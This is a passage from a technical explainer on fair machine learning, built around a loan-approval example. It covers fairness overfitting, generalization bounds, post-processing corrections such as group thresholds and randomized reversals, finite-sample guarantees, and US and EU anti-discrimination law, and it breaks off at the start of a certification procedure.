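But they don't guarantee that the final network satisfies the constraints, and they constructed an example that shows how hard this would be to guarantee. The example is a network with two parameters and a single ReLU, the standard kinked unit of modern networks. SSL-ALM, the switching method and their own method all violate its constraint, and the violation can be arbitrarily large. Theorists have made progress on constrained problems with kinks and random batches, as in *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints* (2026),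 but that paper's motivating applications are robust training and limits on the size of a network's weights, not fairness.

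## Why a constraint met in training can fail on held-out data

Suppose constrained training brings the loan model's demographic parity gap down to 0.05 on the lender's 10,000 records, but among future applicants from the same population the gap turns out to be 0.08. The difference is the fairness generalization gap:

Δ(P) − Δ(S) = 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03.

A positive fairness generalization gap means that the network is less fair in the population than on its training sample. A network with a small generalization gap can still be unfair, because a model with a fairness gap of 0.22 on both the sample and the population has a generalization gap of zero.

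### Luck in the sample

Training can meet a fairness constraint by fitting chance features of the sample. Suppose a network's equal opportunity gap is 0.10 in the population, and the gap measured on the lender's records has a standard error of about 0.020. If the lender had chosen this network without using those records, the measured gap would be 0.05 or less in only about one sample in 175. But training compares many networks on the same records and moves toward those that meet the limit. Among 1,000 networks with a true gap of 0.10 and independent sampling errors, about six would meet a tolerance of 0.05 by luck, and nothing in the training data distinguishes them from networks whose true gap is within the tolerance. The errors of actual networks are correlated because the networks score the same people, but training can choose among far more than 1,000 of them.

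How much a measured gap between groups varies by chance depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. In the loan example, the standard error is 0.011 for the difference in approval rates and 0.020 for the difference in true positive rates, which depends mostly on the 600 repayers in group B. Doubling the lender's records on group A would reduce the second standard error only from 0.0197 to 0.0192, while doubling the records on group B would reduce it to 0.0147.

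### Fairness overfitting on COMPAS and Adult

In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in neural networks. For each training size n, they drew 21 sets of 2n records and split each set in half at random 50 times, training on one half and testing on the other, so each point in their results averages 1,050 runs. They calculated the parity gap from the groups' average scores, not their approval rates.

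On COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, the fairness gap was larger on new data than on the training data for every method, including ordinary training, and most clearly when there were few examples. Some fairness methods slightly reduced this difference, the generalization gap, while others increased it, in some cases doubling it. The increases probably occur because a fairness penalty, unlike ordinary training, favors weights with a small fairness gap on the training data, even if the gap is small only by chance. A model with a larger generalization gap can still be fairer on new data. If a penalty cut the training gap from 0.15 to 0.02 and doubled the generalization gap from 0.01 to 0.02, the fairness gap on new data would fall from 0.16 to 0.04.

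Laakom and colleagues compare the training gap with the average gap on fresh samples of the same size, not with the gap in the population. This matters because chance alone produces a gap in any finite sample. A network with no gap in the population would still show an average gap of about 0.01 in samples the size of the lender's. Their definition cancels this noise and leaves only the difference due to training.

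### A bound on the generalization gap

They also proved an upper bound on the average generalization gap. In its simplest form, for demographic parity, it is approximately

(1/n_A + 1/n_B) × √(n × I / 2).

Here n_A and n_B are the group sizes, n is their total, and I is the mutual information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), between the network's weights and the training records. I is zero if training ignores the data, and large if someone could work out from the weights who was in the sample. For the loan data, the bound is 0.044 × √I, which is 0.44 when I is 100. With two groups of 5,000, it would be 0.028 × √I.

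For equalized odds, the bound uses the size of the smallest cell, n_min, in place of the group sizes. A cell is the set of people who share both a group and an outcome. The bound on the sum of the two differences is then about √(2 × n × I) / n_min. In the loan data, the smallest cell is Group B's 600 repayers, so the bound is 0.24 × √I, more than five times the bound for demographic parity at the same I.

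In this form the bound is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. The demographic parity bound reaches 1, the largest possible gap, when I is about 510 nats. That is less than a tenth of a bit per applicant, and a network that memorizes its data stores far more. Laakom and colleagues therefore derived a tighter version, which uses the random halves from their experiments. They arrange the 2n records in pairs and toss a coin to decide which record of each pair goes into training. The less information the measured gaps carry about the coin tosses, the lower the bound. This version closely tracked the actual generalization gaps on COMPAS and Adult. But estimating it takes many training runs, and it bounds an average over samples and runs, so a lender can't use it to certify a single finished network.

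Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, arrived at almost the same formula by a different route. On average, the population gap is at most the sample gap plus

(1/p_A + 1/p_B) × √((κ + 0.69) / (2n)),

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population and κ is a cap on the information that the weights hold about features and group membership. With κ at 1, the added term for the loan model is 0.058. Without the 0.69, the expression would be identical to the one above.

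A training program usually saves the network at several checkpoints, and someone picks one. Zamani and colleagues' main addition was to show that the bound still holds for the chosen checkpoint if κ is the sum of the information gained in all the updates. If an engineer goes back to the training data to decide when to stop, κ must also include the information gained from doing so. Zamani and colleagues also point out that keeping the protected attribute out of the weights isn't enough. A network can hold no information about anyone's group and still overfit the other features, which makes the gap measured on the sample unreliable.

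### Balanced batches

Because the bound is lowest when the groups are the same size, Laakom and colleagues tried drawing half of every training batch from each group. They tested this with three penalties for demographic parity. DiffDP penalizes the difference in average scores, HSIC penalizes a general measure of dependence between score and group, and Prejudice Remover penalizes their mutual information. The table gives the parity gap on test data without and with balanced batches, for models trained on 2,500 examples from COMPAS and 20,000 from Adult.

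| Dataset and attribute | DiffDP | HSIC | Prejudice Remover |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 0.026 → 0.003 | 0.098 → 0.008 | 0.136 → 0.126 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.017 → 0.005 | 0.055 → 0.016 | 0.151 → 0.142 |
| Adult, sex | 0.038 → 0.020 | 0.026 → 0.007 | 0.026 → 0.007 |
| Adult, race | 0.084 → 0.063 | 0.086 → 0.018 | 0.031 → 0.006 |

Balancing helped every time, though by very different amounts, but it is less clear that it did so by reducing overfitting. The bound depends on the group sizes in the whole dataset, which rearranging the batches doesn't change. On COMPAS with sex as the attribute, the gap for HSIC without balancing was 0.101 with 250 examples and 0.098 with 2,500. Overfitting should shrink with ten times the data, so most of this gap was probably present in training too. Balancing also strengthens the HSIC penalty. For the same difference between the groups' scores, HSIC is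 about 2.4 times as large in a balanced batch as in one with an 80/20 split.

### Networks that memorize their labels

A large enough network can fit every label in its training data. A loan model that does this approves all the repayers in the lender's records and rejects everyone else. Its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups, so the equalized odds gap on the training sample is zero, whatever the network does with new applicants. The multiplier then falls to zero and the constraint stops affecting the weights. Limits on differences in average loss, like those in the census benchmark of Kliachkin and colleagues, have the same weakness. Demographic parity constraints don't have this weakness, because the memorizing network approves 50% of A and 30% of B, which leaves a measurable gap of 0.20 in the training data.

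Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, observed this with MinDiff, a method in the TensorFlow software library that penalizes differences between the groups' score distributions among people with a positive outcome. They trained networks on 162,770 celebrity photographs to recognize blond hair. Only about 1,500 of the photographs show blond men, and the networks missed these much more often than blond women. The researchers varied the width of the network, and from a width of about 11 it could fit the training labels perfectly. The test results, in percentage points, were as follows, with the strongest penalty they tried:

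| Width | Equal opportunity gap, without → with MinDiff | Error, without → with MinDiff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 → 37.1 | 4.7 → 5.5 |
| 9 | 44.8 → 42.4 | 5.3 → 5.5 |
| 13 | 42.8 → 43.1 | 5.5 → 5.7 |
| 64 | 42.5 → 41.6 | 5.0 → 5.4 |

In the networks that could memorize the training data, the training loss reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps. The training gap disappeared at the same point, which left MinDiff with nothing to correct. The table also shows that MinDiff's benefit was already small at a width of 9, before the networks were wide enough to fit all the training data.

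### Early stopping and regularization

If memorization switches the penalty off, one remedy is to prevent memorization, and Veldanda and colleagues tried four ways to do so. Smaller batches helped only networks close to the width at which memorization begins, but the other three techniques could help wider networks too. Early stopping ends training once the loss on validation data starts to rise. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights. Flooding replaces the loss L with |L − b| + b, so training pushes the loss back up whenever it drops below a chosen level b. With these three techniques, the network can still make some mistakes on the training data, which leaves a gap between groups that MinDiff can reduce.

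The researchers compared error rates after giving men and women separate thresholds that held the gap to 10 points. For the widest network, the error was 5.8% without MinDiff and 6.1% with it. Adding early stopping to MinDiff lowered the error to 4.7%, as did adding flooding at the better of two levels. Adding weak weight decay gave 5.1%, but strong weight decay gave 6.6%. With early stopping, a stronger MinDiff penalty meant a lower error, so the penalty itself seems to have helped.

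How well these techniques work depends on the stopping rule and the dataset. The error was 4.7% when the stopping rule used the validation loss alone, and 6.8% when it used the validation loss plus the fairness penalty. On a second dataset, of birds photographed against land or water, early stopping and weight decay worked well, but flooding did little. Engineers therefore have to try several techniques on their own data.

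### Evidence from chest X-rays and faces

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, reported that fairness penalties can make a large network less fair on new data. They trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and compared its AUC for men and women. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. These are the differences between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions:

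| Training | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Penalty for unequal positive rates | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

The training gaps were tiny from the start, so the penalties had almost nothing to reduce. The alarming test results are only weak evidence that the penalties did harm, because the test set had just 234 images, divided between two sexes and five conditions. The validation set had about 44,700, and no penalty moved the gap there by more than 0.004, which is good evidence that the penalties achieved little. The equalized odds penalty also used FNNC's formula, which has the wrong denominators. Only the equal loss penalty narrowed the test gap, but it widened the differences between age groups for the condition where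 it helped most.

Their work on face recognition shows how the choice of held-out data can mislead. One method made the network separate women's faces from each other more strongly during training. It cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.3 to 1.4 points on validation photographs, but the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on test photographs. The validation set contained new photographs of people who were also in the training set, while the test set showed only new people, as a deployed system would encounter.

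### Separate data for the multipliers

A more direct remedy is to check the constraint on data not used to fit the weights. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) adapted their two-player game to do this in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. They split the data in half. One player fits the weights on the first half, using a surrogate for the constraint. The other player counts the actual violations on the second half, the validation data, and raises or lowers the multipliers accordingly. If the network memorizes the first half, its violations still show up on the second, so the multipliers keep rising.

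The method improves the bound because the validation data are used to choose among far fewer networks. Once the training half is fixed, each value of the multiplier leads to one network, so a program that considers 100 values chooses among only 100 networks, even if each has millions of weights. Suppose the lender's validation half holds 4,000 people from A and 1,000 from B. For a single network chosen beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured approval gap within 0.048 of the true one with 95% confidence. The margin grows to 0.072 to cover 100 networks at once, and to 0.090 for 10,000. If the same data were used to set both the weights and the multiplier, the margin would have to cover every network that the weights could produce.

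Cotter and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. The excess violation on new data depends on the number of constraints and the size of the validation set, but not on the complexity of the network, although the bound on accuracy still does. One version of the proof assumes that the program can find nearly the best weights for any multiplier, and another assumes strongly convex losses, which rules out neural networks. The algorithm they used in practice updates weights and multipliers together and has no guarantee, because the weights depend on the whole history of multipliers.

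They compared it with the usual method, which used all the training data for both jobs, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The excess is how far the worst constraint went over its limit. For the two-dataset method, the third column refers to the validation half.

| Dataset and method | Test error | Excess where training enforced the limit | Excess on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, no constraint | 0.156 | 0.077 | 0.075 |
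| Adult, one dataset | 0.156 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Adult, two datasets | 0.169 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS, no constraint | 0.353 | 0.004 | 0.046 |
| COMPAS, one dataset | 0.353 | −0.005 | 0.038 |
| COMPAS, two datasets | 0.378 | −0.003 | 0.004 |
| Communities and Crime, no constraint | 0.142 | 0.231 | 0.300 |
| Communities and Crime, one dataset | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.022 |
| Communities and Crime, two datasets | 0.199 | 0.000 | −0.008 |

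The experiments used deliberately oversized neural networks for Adult and COMPAS, and a linear model for Communities and Crime, a dataset on crime rates in US communities. The COMPAS rows show why this kind of limit can't be enforced using the training data. The unconstrained network had a much lower error in training than on test data (0.216 against 0.353) and exceeded the limit in training by only 0.004. The constraint therefore had little to correct, and the amount by which the network exceeded the limit on test data barely changed. Checking the constraint on separate data removed most of that excess.

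On a fourth dataset, for matching business listings, the test excess was 0.073 when training used one dataset and 0.072 when it used two. That task had more than 16 constraints, and neither method fully met them even on the data used to enforce them. In simulations, separate data helped more as the network got larger.

With this method, the error on COMPAS rose by 2.5 percentage points, at least partly because the weights were fitted to half as much data. A lender could instead use all the data for training and set a stricter limit, but the experiments did not compare the two options.

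Cherepanova and colleagues' results seem to contradict these, but their method was different. They applied their penalties to held-out X-rays and found test gaps of 0.054 to 0.091, all worse than the 0.047 from ordinary training. According to *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), they first trained the network without constraints and then fine-tuned all of it on the held-out set. Every weight could therefore adapt to those images, which in effect became training data, whereas in the two-dataset method the validation data influence only the multipliers. The penalties were also poor surrogates for a difference in AUC, since they didn't reduce it even on the images used for fine-tuning. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning* suggests adjusting only the final layer, which leaves far fewer weights that can fit noise in a small sample.

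### Differences between training runs

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce networks with different fairness gaps. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) traced most of this variation to the random order of the training data. Other sources of randomness, such as the starting weights, had little effect. The gap also changed a lot between consecutive passes through the data within a run, so stopping one pass later might give a noticeably different result.

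The variation is sometimes small. Five runs of the method in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021), with different seeds but the same data split, had a standard deviation of 0.006 on its demographic parity measure and 0.005 on its equalized odds measure. A single run can't show whether the variation is large or small, so a difference between two methods run once each may come only from the shuffling.

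Training with several seeds and keeping the network that tests fairest again selects partly by luck. Suppose the lender trains ten networks, all with a true equal opportunity gap of 0.10, and tests them on 2,000 held-out applicants, of whom 120 are repayers from group B. Each measured gap has a standard error of about 0.044. If the errors were independent, the lowest of the ten measured gaps would be about 0.03 on average, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. In practice the errors are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but the lender still needs fresh records to measure the gap of the network it has picked.

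## Correcting the decisions of a trained model

A lender with a trained network, perhaps from an outside vendor, can still use post-processing to change how the network's output is used to decide who gets a loan. The new decision rule has only a few settings, so choosing them on fresh records carries much less risk of overfitting than constrained training does.

### Separate thresholds

A group's ROC curve plots its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis for every possible threshold. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the lender rejects everyone, to (1, 1), where it approves everyone. The loan model's single threshold puts group A at (0.20, 0.80) and group B at (0.10, 0.70).

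With a separate threshold for each group, the lender can choose one point on each curve. Closing the equal opportunity gap requires two points at the same height, which always exist if the curves are continuous. Equalized odds is harder because both groups have to be at the same point, and the curves may meet only at the two ends. Hardt and colleagues solved this by choosing between thresholds at random. If the lender applies one threshold to a random half of a group and another to the rest, the group's rates fall halfway between the two points. By changing the split, the lender can reach any point on the line between them, including points below the curve.

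### Equalized odds from decisions alone

The method works even if the lender sees only the network's decisions and not its scores. In group A, the lender can keep every decision, which gives (0.20, 0.80), reverse every decision, which gives (0.80, 0.20), reject everyone, or approve everyone. By choosing randomly among these options, the lender can reach any point in the quadrilateral with those four corners. Group B's quadrilateral has (0.10, 0.70) and (0.90, 0.30) in place of the first two corners.

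Equalized odds requires a point that lies in both shapes, and the best candidates are on the upper edge of their overlap. Starting from (0, 0), A's edge rises with a slope of 4 and B's with a slope of 7, so A's edge is the lower one. After (0.10, 0.70), B's edge flattens to a slope of 1/3, and A's edge catches up with it where

4x = 0.70 + (x − 0.10) / 3.

The solution is x = 2/11, at a height of 8/11. To bring both groups there, the lender reverses 1 in 11 approvals in A and 1 in 11 rejections in B, at random:

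| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 × 10/11 = 8/11 | 0.70 + 0.30 × 1/11 = 8/11 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 × 10/11 = 2/11 | 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/11 = 2/11 |

This corner is the most accurate common point because moving away from it along either edge lowers accuracy. The 10,000 applicants include 4,600 repayers and 5,400 non-repayers. Moving right along B's edge adds 54 bad loans and only about 15 good ones for each 0.01 increase in the false positive rate. Moving left along A's edge prevents 54 bad loans but loses 184 good ones for each 0.01 decrease.

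The correction lowers accuracy from 80.8% to 77.6%. About 364 people in A lose their loans, and 291 of them would have repaid. About 131 people in B gain loans, and 115 of them would not repay. If the lender only needs equal true positive rates, the option that loses the least accuracy is to reverse 1 in 8 approvals in A, which gives an accuracy of 77.8%. This is levelling down, because it lowers A's true positive rate to 0.70 and benefits nobody in B.

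### The linear program

For each of the two groups, the lender chooses the probability of granting a loan when the network approves an applicant and the probability when it rejects one. Accuracy and the error rates are all weighted sums of these four probabilities, so finding the most accurate rule is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

The program can easily allow a tolerance by keeping each difference between −ε and ε instead of at zero. With ε = 0.05, the best rule reverses 1 in 22 approvals in A and 1 in 22 rejections in B, with an accuracy of 79.2%. In this example, each 0.01 the lender removes from the gap lowers accuracy by about 0.32 percentage points.

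The number of pairs to compare grows quickly as groups are added. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, avoid this by adding a central rate to the program and requiring every group to be within ε/2 of it. This is equivalent to limiting every pairwise difference to ε, but ten groups require only ten comparisons instead of 45.

### Why scores do better

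Random reversals reject strong applicants as often as weak ones, whereas changing the threshold affects only borderline applicants. Suppose slightly raising the threshold for group A rejects another 160 repayers and 160 non-repayers, and lowering the threshold for group B approves another 36 repayers and 84 non-repayers. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16. No decisions are random, and accuracy is 80.3%, only half a percentage point below the original model's.

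In this example, the two ROC curves happen to cross at a useful point. If A's curve were above B's everywhere, the lender would have to use a lottery to make its decisions in A as inaccurate as those in B. Hardt and colleagues show that equalized odds limits every group's true positive rate to that of the lowest curve at each false positive rate.

Hardt and colleagues estimated the effect on profit using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender makes money only on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit because the scores predicted default less well for minority groups than for white people. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because the lender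 bears the cost of poor predictions and so has a reason to improve them.

### Moving scores to a common distribution

Demographic parity doesn't depend on the outcome, so a lender can achieve it by giving both groups the same distribution of scores. The lender then approves the same share of each group at any threshold. Finding the smallest changes to the scores that achieve this is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total change. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) sets out three steps: estimate each group's score distribution, find a common distribution that is close to all of them (their barycenter), and map each group's scores to it.

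If the cost is the squared change in score, the best map keeps each person's rank within the group and averages the groups' scores at that rank, weighted by group size. Take three typical applicants from each group, with A making up 80% of the population:

| Rank in group | Score in A | Score in B | Common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Highest | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

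With a threshold of 0.5, two of the three applicants in A and one of the three in B get loans under the original scores. Under the common scores, two applicants in each group get loans. B's scores move four times as far as A's because A has four times the weight.

The result depends on how the change in scores is measured. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) minimizes the average absolute change instead of the squared change. In the example, that would leave A's scores unchanged and move B's scores all the way to A's.

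A lender who only needs decisions can map scores directly to "approve" or "reject", as Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) do in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*. If scores are exact probabilities, approving someone with a score of 0.70 adds 0.30 to the expected number of errors, and rejecting that person adds 0.70. They proved that the map with the fewest expected errors, among those that satisfy demographic parity, has the lowest error of any rule that satisfies it, if rules can use group membership and lotteries. For the applicants in the table, that error is 29.3%, compared with 26.7% for the original threshold. Inaccurate scores raise the error, but the map still produces parity because parity depends only on how the scores are distributed.

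Parity across a whole population may ignore relevant differences between people. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) aims instead for counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's prediction to have the same distribution as if they belonged to another group. The paper assumes that everyone has an underlying ability that is independent of group, and that the features reveal it. Counterfactual fairness then amounts to demographic parity among people of equal ability. The method divides ability into bands and maps scores to a common distribution within each band.

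The method was tested on predictions of US law students' first-year grades. When ability was estimated from a causal model, the method left 0.9% of the original unfairness, while a map without ability bands left 8.8%. Both had an error about 5% above the original model's. With a different estimate of ability, the method left 20%, and the map without bands made the unfairness more than 16 times worse. The result therefore depends heavily on how well researchers can measure ability.

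Generali Lince and colleagues also derived the best partial correction. To reduce unfairness to a quarter of its original level, a designer averages the original and corrected predictions with equal weight, which adds a quarter as much squared error as the full correction.

### The most accurate fair rule

Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, give a formula for the most accurate rule within a fairness limit, assuming that the lender knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying. For demographic parity, the lender approves people whose chance exceeds

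0.5 + λ / (2 p_A) in group A, and 0.5 − λ / (2 p_B) in group B,

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. With a λ of 0.08, the thresholds are 0.55 for A and 0.30 for B. The surcharge of 0.1 and discount of 0.4 in the earlier example of the reductions method imply exactly the same thresholds. In the ideal case, then, constrained training and post-processing arrive at the same rule.

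For equal opportunity, the thresholds are

1 / (2 − λ / r_A) in group A, and 1 / (2 + λ / r_B) in group B,

where r_A and r_B are the shares of all applicants who are repayers in A and repayers in B, here 0.40 and 0.06. A λ of 0.04 gives 0.53 for A and 0.375 for B. The smaller group's threshold moves further because each additional approval has a larger effect on its true positive rate.

A plug-in method uses the network's scores in place of the exact probabilities and chooses λ from data. Good scores are enough to make the result nearly optimal. Hardt and colleagues measured how close a score is to the ideal one by comparing the shares of people the two scores place above each threshold, within each group and outcome. If these shares never differ by more than 0.01, the corrected rule's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible under equalized odds by at most 0.028, where the loss from a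 mistake is at most 1.

### What finite samples guarantee

Hou and Zhang choose λ using records that were not used to train the network. They raise it from zero until the measured gap is below the tolerance ε by a safety margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in the population is at most ε. This holds for any data distribution and any network, as long as the records are independent draws, scores don't tie at the threshold, and ε is at least twice the margin.

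For equal opportunity with a δ of 0.05, the margin is about

189 × (1/√n_A + 1/√n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of repayers in the two groups. Group B's 600 repayers account for 72% of the margin in the loan example. The margin there is 10.7, and a gap can't exceed 1, so the guarantee says nothing about this lender. Hou and Zhang didn't try to find the smallest constant, and they used a much smaller margin in their experiments, without a proof that it is large enough. These are their results on Adult over 100 random splits, with a separate threshold for each sex:

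| Tolerance | Average gap | Gap exceeded in 5% of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.060 | 0.151 |
| 0.06 | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.151 |
| 0.08 | 0.053 | 0.112 | 0.150 |
| 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.124 | 0.150 |

The average gap was within every tolerance, but at each tolerance, more than 5% of runs had a gap that exceeded it. Part of the excess is probably due to noise in the test data, which contained only about 600 high-income women.

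*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) proved a similar result for equalized odds. After correction, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nP), where P is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. In the loan example, this is the repayers in group B, who make up 6% of the population. The rate again doesn't depend on the network's complexity. The paper also constructs a case in which constrained training alone leaves a gap that grows with the number of candidate models.

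Counterfactual fairness requires more data because the method must estimate a separate score distribution for each group in each ability band. Generali Lince and colleagues proved that with n records, unfairness falls at a rate of about n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes about eight times as many records, compared with four times for the methods above. The added squared error falls at the same rate, and they proved that no method can improve on that rate. The guarantee can become meaningless when one group is very small. With 10,000 records and 15 bands, the bound on the probability of failure is negligible if the smaller group makes up 20% of the population, but it exceeds 1 if that group makes up 2%.

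### When correction is far from optimal

A correction can only use information that the network's output contains. Woodworth and colleagues give an example in which training discards the information a fair rule would need. Suppose half of all applicants repay, group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, and one other feature, say savings, matches it 90% of the time in both groups. A classifier trained to make the fewest errors uses only group membership. Its decisions are the same for everyone in a group, so the only corrections that satisfy equalized odds ignore the applicant and are wrong half the time. A rule based on savings alone would satisfy equalized odds and be wrong only 10% of the time.

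The example depends on the network giving only decisions. If it gave exact probabilities, people with savings would score 0.99 in the first group and 0.32 in the second, while those without savings would score 0.68 and 0.01. A threshold of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would recover the rule based on savings. But Woodworth and colleagues showed that scores can also fail if the model is too restricted to use both features.

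Their remedy is to train with a fairness constraint on half the data and correct the result on the other half. If training has already reduced the equalized odds gap to 0.02, the correction adds at most 0.02 to the error. The large comparison by Cruz and Hardt, described in a later section, suggests that ordinary networks don't often lose the necessary information.

Correction can also go wrong if the lender trusts scores that aren't calibrated. If scores are calibrated, then 30% of people with a score of 0.3, for example, repay. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, distinguish between measuring the gap on fresh records and computing it from the scores as if they were true probabilities. The second method needs no new outcomes but can be badly wrong. Suppose the 1,440 rejected applicants in B have an average score of 0.05, although 12.5% of them would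 repay. The scores then imply 72 repayers among them instead of 180, and a true positive rate of 420 / 492 = 0.85 instead of 0.70. The lender would conclude that B does better than A and raise B's threshold. On Adult, Hou and Zhang compared their method, which counts decisions to estimate the gap, with an earlier plug-in rule that estimates it from predicted probabilities. At a tolerance of 0.04, the earlier rule's gap exceeded 0.115 in 5% of runs, almost twice the figure for their method.

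Equal opportunity can also sharply reduce the number of correct decisions when places are limited. For example, a clinic might have 20 appointments and two groups of 1,000 patients, each with 100 sick people. The model can identify 20 sick patients in one group with certainty but cannot tell who is sick in the other. Without a constraint, the clinic would see 20 sick patients. Under equal opportunity, it would give about 18 appointments to random people in the other group and see fewer than four sick patients in total. Bachmat and Livni Navon proved that this loss has no upper limit as the information about one group gets worse. They propose counting only the sick patients whom the clinic could have seen if it had given all its appointments to their group.

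### Lotteries

Randomized corrections make the rates fair across groups but treat individuals arbitrarily, as do the randomized mixtures from constrained training. In the loan example, 364 people in A lose a loan that the network had approved, and the lender can give them no reason except the random draw. Someone who loses the draw may also win by applying again. The lender could prevent this by fixing each person's draw in advance, but would still have no better reason to give.

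A lender can reduce the role of chance by using scores, which limits the lottery to people whose scores fall between two thresholds. Equal opportunity and demographic parity usually need no lottery at all. Hou and Zhang's final rule for equal opportunity, for example, is deterministic. But if the scores take only a few values, many people may tie at the threshold, and the lender may have to choose among them at random.

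### US and EU law

All the rules so far require knowing each applicant's group at the moment of decision. Lenders may not have this information, and using it openly is legally risky.

US civil rights law recognizes two forms of discrimination. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued by fourteen state attorneys general in September 2026, describes them as deliberately treating groups differently and applying a neutral rule that has an unjustified disparate impact. Avoiding one can create a risk of the other. A single threshold that turns away more repayers in B could lead to a disparate impact claim, while separate thresholds could lead to a claim of intentional discrimination. The attorneys general accuse the federal government of trying to weaken disparate impact protection, and argue that the President and federal agencies can't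 rewrite laws that Congress passed.

The federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention cutoffs, but it forbids discrimination on these and other grounds in any aspect of a credit transaction. It makes an exception for certain programs that serve disadvantaged people. Outside such a program, a lower threshold for one race or sex would be hard to defend, even if the lender meant to reduce a disparity.

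EU law also forbids both direct discrimination and neutral rules that put a group at an unjustified disadvantage. Directive 2000/43/EC covers racial and ethnic origin, and Directive 2004/113/EC covers sex in access to goods and services. Both let member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to these characteristics. Neither mentions decision thresholds, so a lender would have to show that its national law allows a lower threshold as such a measure. In a related case in 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, but this permission does not cover applying different thresholds.

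### Correcting without the group

A group-blind rule uses group membership to design the correction but not to decide on an applicant. Hou and Zhang show that the best such rule estimates the applicant's group from the other features and adjusts the threshold accordingly. For demographic parity in the loan example, with a λ of 0.08, the threshold is

0.5 + 0.25 × (chance of belonging to A − 0.80).

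The threshold is still 0.55 for someone whose features indicate A with certainty and 0.30 for someone whose features indicate B with certainty. If the features suggest an even chance of either group, the threshold is 0.425. A member of A who resembles a typical member of B therefore gets B's lower threshold. A court might see the estimated group as a stand-in for the protected attribute, so a group-blind rule may not avoid the legal problem.

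The cost depends on how well the features reveal the group. Hou and Zhang calculated the error of the ideal equal opportunity rules on simulated data:

| Tolerance | Error when the rule knows the group | Error when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.217 |
| 0.14 | 0.157 | 0.235 |
| 0.08 | 0.161 | 0.263 |

Tightening the tolerance from 0.20 to 0.08 adds 0.6 percentage points to the error if the rule uses the group as an input, and 4.6 points if it doesn't. With real samples the difference can grow, because errors in estimating the group add to errors in estimating repayment. On the Adult dataset, though, Hou and Zhang found almost no difference, with an error of about 15% for both kinds of rule at every tolerance, probably because other columns in the data reveal a person's sex well.

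Xian and Zhao's linear program also has a group-blind version, but its fairness depends on the model that predicts the group. They proved that the remaining gap is small if this model is multicalibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities are right on average within many overlapping sets of people. If the model misclassifies many members of B as members of A, the correction gives them the wrong threshold and the gap may remain.

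In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) propose a simpler correction for networks that take the protected attribute as an input. They run the network twice for each applicant, once with each value of the attribute, and average the two scores. Across three datasets and three types of model, this reduced the demographic parity gap by up to 38% and changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. But averaging removes only the network's direct use of the attribute. If the loan network did not take group membership as an input, both runs would give the same score, and the demographic parity gap would still be 0.22.

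## Certifying a fairness gap on held-out data

After post-processing, the lender has a finished model and a gap measured on some records. To promise that the gap in the population is at most ε, the lender needs a certificate. The simplest kind treats the network as a black box and uses only its decisions about held-out people, their groups and, for some criteria, their outcomes.

### The procedure

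1. Split the records at random into three parts. Fit the network on the training part, and set thresholds and other corrections on the correction part.
2. Fix the model. From now on, nobody changes its weights, its thresholds or the software that runs it.
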